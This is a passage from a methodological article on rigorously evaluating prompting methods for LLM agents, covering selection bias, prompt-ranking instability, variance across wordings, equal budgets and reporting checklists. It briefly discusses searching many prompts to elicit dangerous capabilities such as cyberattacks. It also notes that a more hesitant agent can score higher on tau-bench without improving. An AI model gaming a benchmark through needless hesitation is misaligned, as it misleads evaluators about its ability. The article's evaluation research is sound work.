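*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) shows how much choosing a prompt on the test data can inflate its measured gain. In 12 runs, an automatic optimizer searched for prompts that detect toxic text in several languages, testing between 5 and 17 candidates per run. The candidate that scored best on the test data seemed to beat the one the optimizer had returned by 2.1 points. When the researchers instead picked the best candidate on half of the test data and scored it on the other half, its advantage averaged −0.1 points over 200 different splits.

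Some agent benchmarks have too few tasks to split into one set for choosing a prompt and another for measuring its performance. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes a statistical correction that gives a valid interval for the best-scoring prompt's true performance without setting data aside. It allows for candidates whose scores depend on each other, as they usually do when every prompt runs on the same tasks. The correction addresses luck in the selection, not unequal tuning, so the baseline still needs to be tuned as much as the new method.

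### Winners that change with the sample

A second sample of tasks may also favour a different prompt. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects). They tested three small open models without tools. They drew five random samples each of 50, 100 and 200 questions, and scored all 20 prompts on every sample.

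A high correlation between prompt rankings doesn't guarantee that the same prompt will rank first in different samples. For Mistral-7B, rankings from samples of 200 mathematics questions had an average correlation of 0.88, but two samples agreed on the best prompt only 20% of the time. With 200 MMLU questions, a different prompt ranked first for the same model in each of five samples.

This instability matters less to someone who only wants a good prompt. Du and colleagues found that the changes in rank occurred mostly among prompts with similar average scores, while clearly bad prompts stayed near the bottom. Picking any of the leading prompts should therefore lose little performance, which fits the toxicity result. The instability is a bigger problem for a paper that singles out one prompt as the best and explains why its phrases work.

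Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound:

average score − z × (standard deviation / √number of samples)

Du and colleagues set z to 1. The rule favors a prompt that does well consistently over one with a slightly higher average but more variable scores. To test it, they chose prompts using four samples and scored them on the fifth. Across the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size, the rule did better than choosing by the average in six, worse in four and the same in eight. The largest improvement was from 22.8% to 31.2%, but both figures had standard deviations of about 13 points across samples. They say that the rule matched or improved on the average throughout the mathematics tests, but in their results it did worse in two of the nine. The rule takes no extra work to apply, but these results don't establish that it helps.

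### How many wordings are enough

Once the method and the baseline each have their prompts, both should be run with the same wordings of any text they share, such as the task template. Each wording then gives one value of g(w). The method's own instruction has no counterpart in the baseline, so it also needs several versions, each paired with a different wording of the template.

Suppose the gain averages 6 points and has a standard deviation of 5 across wordings. The 95% interval for the average gain is

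6 ± t × 5/√n

where n is the number of wordings and t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for estimating the standard deviation from a small sample. With five wordings, t is 2.776 and the margin is 6.2 points, so the interval runs from −0.2 to 12.2. With ten, t is 2.262, the margin is 3.6, and the interval runs from 2.4 to 9.6. The same average gain is compatible with no gain at all in the first case but not in the second.

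This calculation ignores noise from the choice of tasks, which would widen both intervals. It also treats the wordings as a random sample of those that competent developers would write. Ten light edits of one sentence are a poor sample and would make the interval too narrow.

The interval covers only the average gain, but a developer will use one wording. If gains are normally distributed with these values, about 11.5% of wordings turn the gain into a loss. There is a 54% chance that a test of five wordings would include no such wording, and a 29% chance for a test of ten. Finding no losses in five wordings is therefore weak evidence that losses are rare. Papers should report the number of wordings and the standard deviation along with the range.

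Writing the wordings needn't take long, since they can be generated automatically. In tests on single questions, Mizrahi and colleagues found that 10% to 16% of their automatic paraphrases were faulty, but removing the faulty ones hardly changed how the models ranked. In an agent task, however, a paraphrase that drops one detail can make success impossible, so somebody should read all ten.

### Repeated runs and equal budgets

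*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured how much an agent's score changes from run to run, using 60,000 attempts by three models in two scaffolds. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run was used, and the variation persisted when the models always picked the most probable token. A gain of 2 or 3 points is therefore weak evidence for a method if it comes from one run of the method and one of the baseline.

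Repeating runs matters even more when the two sides of a comparison make different numbers of model calls. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of web agents, notes that a method with more calls has more chances to hit a bad environment state. It ran each agent three times and reported the shares of tasks solved at least once and every time. A wide gap between the two means that many results depend on luck. Rabanser and colleagues summarise this consistency in one number by scoring each task (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task over repeated runs. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time.

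Even with several runs, researchers should compare methods task by task. *MARO* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, ran every configuration three times and compared the systems on each question before averaging.

A paper should report how much computation a method uses alongside its gain, because extra computation can raise a score by itself, as voting over 21 chains of thought did in the 2022 ReAct paper. If a method uses three times as many tokens as its baseline, a fairer test lets the baseline use just as many, perhaps for longer reasoning or a vote over several answers. A second attempt is fair only if the agent can tell, without seeing the grader's verdict, that the first one failed.

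### Average, best and worst

With the invented scores from the first section, the result depends on how the scores are summarized. The method leads by 3 points on average and by 5 (62 against 57) if each side uses its best prompt, but trails by 4 (49 against 53) if each uses its worst.

The average score across prompts is the right summary for a claim about a method, because it describes what to expect from a wording that nobody has tuned. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it to developers presenting a new model, and recommend the best prompt's score to someone building a single application, who can tune one fixed template and will never use the others. The worst prompt's score is the most relevant when the public writes the requests or when a single failure has serious consequences.

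Tests of a model's capabilities may also need the best prompt, especially if the capability is dangerous. Someone who wants to misuse a model will keep trying until a prompt works, so an average over ordinary wordings would understate the risk. If the best of 50 prompts gets a model to complete a cyberattack on fresh test tasks, the model can do it, however badly the other 49 performed. A failure is harder to interpret, because a longer search might have succeeded. The report should therefore state how many prompts the testers tried and how they looked for them.

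Best and average scores can give very different impressions of a model. On one task in the tests by Mizrahi and colleagues, choosing a rhyming word, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B had the highest best-prompt scores of 16 models, at 74%. Their averages were 17% and 15%. The team also defines a combined score:

best × [1 − (best − average)]

This gives Falcon 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. The combined score is meant for choosing a model for many applications at once, where both peak performance and robustness matter. The two separate numbers are more useful for judging a prompting method, because a low product can come from either a low peak or a large drop.

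### PromptEval

Fully testing 100 templates takes 100 times as much computation as testing one. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduce PromptEval, which estimates every template's score from a small fraction of those evaluations. The method borrows from educational testing, where statisticians compare pupils who answered different questions.

In its simplest form, each template i has a quality θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ. The probability of a correct answer is

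P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

PromptEval spreads a limited number of tests evenly over templates and questions, then fits the θ and β values to the results. It predicts the missing results and combines them with the observed ones to estimate each template's score. On MMLU, Polo and colleagues estimated the spread of scores over 100 templates with the number of tests needed to evaluate two templates in full.

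The output is a distribution, which a researcher can summarize in different ways. Polo and colleagues treat the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as a low-end result for users who know little about prompting. The 95% quantile has an advantage over the single best prompt's score because it doesn't keep rising as more prompts are tested.

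PromptEval is promising for agents but still needs testing. Polo and colleagues evaluated it on single-answer benchmarks. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so sampling 2% of the full grid gives nearly 300 answers per template. On an agent benchmark with 50 tasks, 2% would give one attempt per template.

The simple formula also assumes that a better template multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. A wording that discourages tool calls violates this assumption because it lowers performance most on tasks that need a tool. Estimating the distribution of a gain requires results for the method and the baseline under the same wordings. Subtracting the baseline's 5% quantile from the method's doesn't give the 5% quantile of the gain, because the two may do badly under different wordings.

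### Checks specific to agents

A gain can pass all seven checks and still have a different cause from the one the method's authors propose. The next table lists tests that help identify the cause when the method involves reasoning and tools.

| Check | What to do | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo reasoning | Replace the thoughts with irrelevant text of similar length, and run act-only prompting too | The content of the thoughts helped, when the extra text or the format did |
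| Changed exemplars | Use exemplars from other tasks on both sides, with every command listed in the prompt | The method helped, when close resemblance between exemplar and task did |
| Native and plain-text calling | Run both sides in both formats | The method changed the reasoning, when it changed how many calls the program could read |
| Call frequency | Report it for each wording | The model used its tools better, when it only used them more often |
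| Supplied tool results | Put the results in the prompt, under the same wordings | The model can't use the information, when it never fetched it |
| Stops at the budget | Report how many attempts reached the limit on tokens, steps or calls | The method reasons badly, when it ran out of room |

The ALFWorld re-test showed that a placebo run means little without the act-only run. The supplied-results check suits tasks where a single tool result settles the answer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski recommend reporting both call frequency and supplied results, along with how many calls the program rejected and how many the model repeated. They warn that a steady call frequency doesn't prove steady behaviour, since a model can call a tool equally often under two prompt wordings but on different questions.

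The Agentic Benchmark Checklist adds a comparison with an agent that does nothing. On the airline half of τ-bench, an agent that returns an empty reply passes 38% of the tasks, because the correct action on those tasks is to leave the database unchanged. This is higher than the 35% that Zhu and colleagues cite for an agent based on GPT-4o. A prompt that makes an agent more hesitant could therefore raise its score without making it better at handling customers. Reporting separate scores for tasks that require a database change and tasks that don't would reveal this.

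### What existing checklists cover

Most of these checks already appear in published guidance, but they are scattered. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 13 items on reporting, including statistical significance and results for trivial agents. It is mainly for people who build benchmarks, and none of these items covers the number of prompt wordings tested or the tuning of baselines. A paper about prompting could therefore satisfy all 13 with a single prompt that happened to score well.

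*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a standard for software-engineering research, requires confidence intervals, the number of runs, the exact prompts, the model version and the date. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes publishing full logs of every step, with fixed versions of the tasks and environment. The checklist in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) is the closest match to the second check, covering the baseline's source, its tuning budget and any changes made to it. Older guidance can omit agents entirely. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that review clinical evidence, followed two reporting guidelines and found that neither had an item for the harness or for an automated judge.

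In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two reports whose scores for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, the researchers knew that the scaffolds differed but still couldn't decide which score to cite. They then audited 12 benchmark papers, eight of them about agents, on how fully each described its evaluation. The agent papers averaged 0.38 out of 1.

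A few other audits counted how often researchers report particular details. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) examined papers that use language models in software engineering.

| Detail reported | Share | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, word for word | 69.6% | Software-engineering papers |
| Any account of prompt tuning | 46.5% | Software-engineering papers |
| Results for different prompts | 44.1% | Software-engineering papers |
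| Exact model version | 16.4% | Software-engineering papers |
| Code | 83% | 24 autonomous research agents |
| Random seeds or logs | 38% | 24 autonomous research agents |
| Statistical significance | 1 of 10 | Agent benchmarks |
| Results for a trivial agent | 1 of 10 | Agent benchmarks |
| Inference cost | 0 of 8 | Agent-benchmark papers |
| Exact, unchangeable copy of the environment | 0 of 8 | Agent-benchmark papers |

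A prompt is of limited use to someone repeating the experiment if they can't tell which model received it. A company can also change the model behind a name without announcing it, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the date of the run as well.

Their audit is a small pilot with a single scorer. It covers papers that introduce benchmarks, several of them now years old. Papers that propose prompting methods may do better or worse. The zero for cost slightly understates what was reported, because one paper did give its number of model calls, which the scoring rules didn't count. None of these audits measured how often authors tune their baseline as carefully as their method, and the 46.5% suggests that readers often can't find out.

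Mizrahi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may withhold prompts to avoid leaks, since a published prompt can end up in a later model's training data. Researchers can reduce that risk by publishing the prompts they tested and keeping a few equivalent ones private for future tests.

### A version for small budgets

On a benchmark of 100 tasks, testing a method and its baseline under ten prompt wordings, with three runs per wording, takes 6,000 attempts. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of about $1.84 per attempt, this test would cost roughly $11,000. Many academic groups can't spend that on one comparison.

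The cheapest saving is to change the wording each time instead of repeating the same prompt. For a fixed set of tasks, the variance of the average gain is roughly

σ_w²/W + σ_e²/(W × T × K)

where W is the number of wordings, T the number of tasks and K the number of runs per wording. σ_w is the standard deviation of the true gain across wordings, and σ_e covers the luck in single attempts. Suppose σ_w is 5 points and the budget allows ten attempts per task on each side. Ten runs of one wording leave a standard error of 5 points from the wording alone. One run of each of ten wordings reduces it to 1.6 points, and the second term is the same either way.

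A minimum version could use the same 100 tasks but give each task only three of the ten wordings, chosen at random. The method and the baseline get the same three wordings. This takes 600 attempts and would cost about $1,100 at the same price. Mizrahi and colleagues similarly saved money on commercial models by drawing a random paraphrase for each question.

The minimum version is less precise. If single attempts vary about as much as Claude's did on the airline tasks, its margin of error is about 7 points, compared with about 4 for the full version. It can detect a gain of 10 points but would often miss one of 5. It also can't separate the effect of wording on a particular task from chance, because that requires repeating some tasks with the same wording.

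The team should write all ten wordings before the first run and report the results for every one. Because the team doesn't pick a winner, it has no selection bias to correct and doesn't need to set tasks aside. The logs already contain call frequency, rejected calls, stops at the budget and token counts, so reporting them takes no extra attempts. Tests with placebo thoughts and changed exemplars can wait until a gain has passed the first test. A team that can't run even 600 attempts can still publish its result as a claim about one prompt on one set of tasks.
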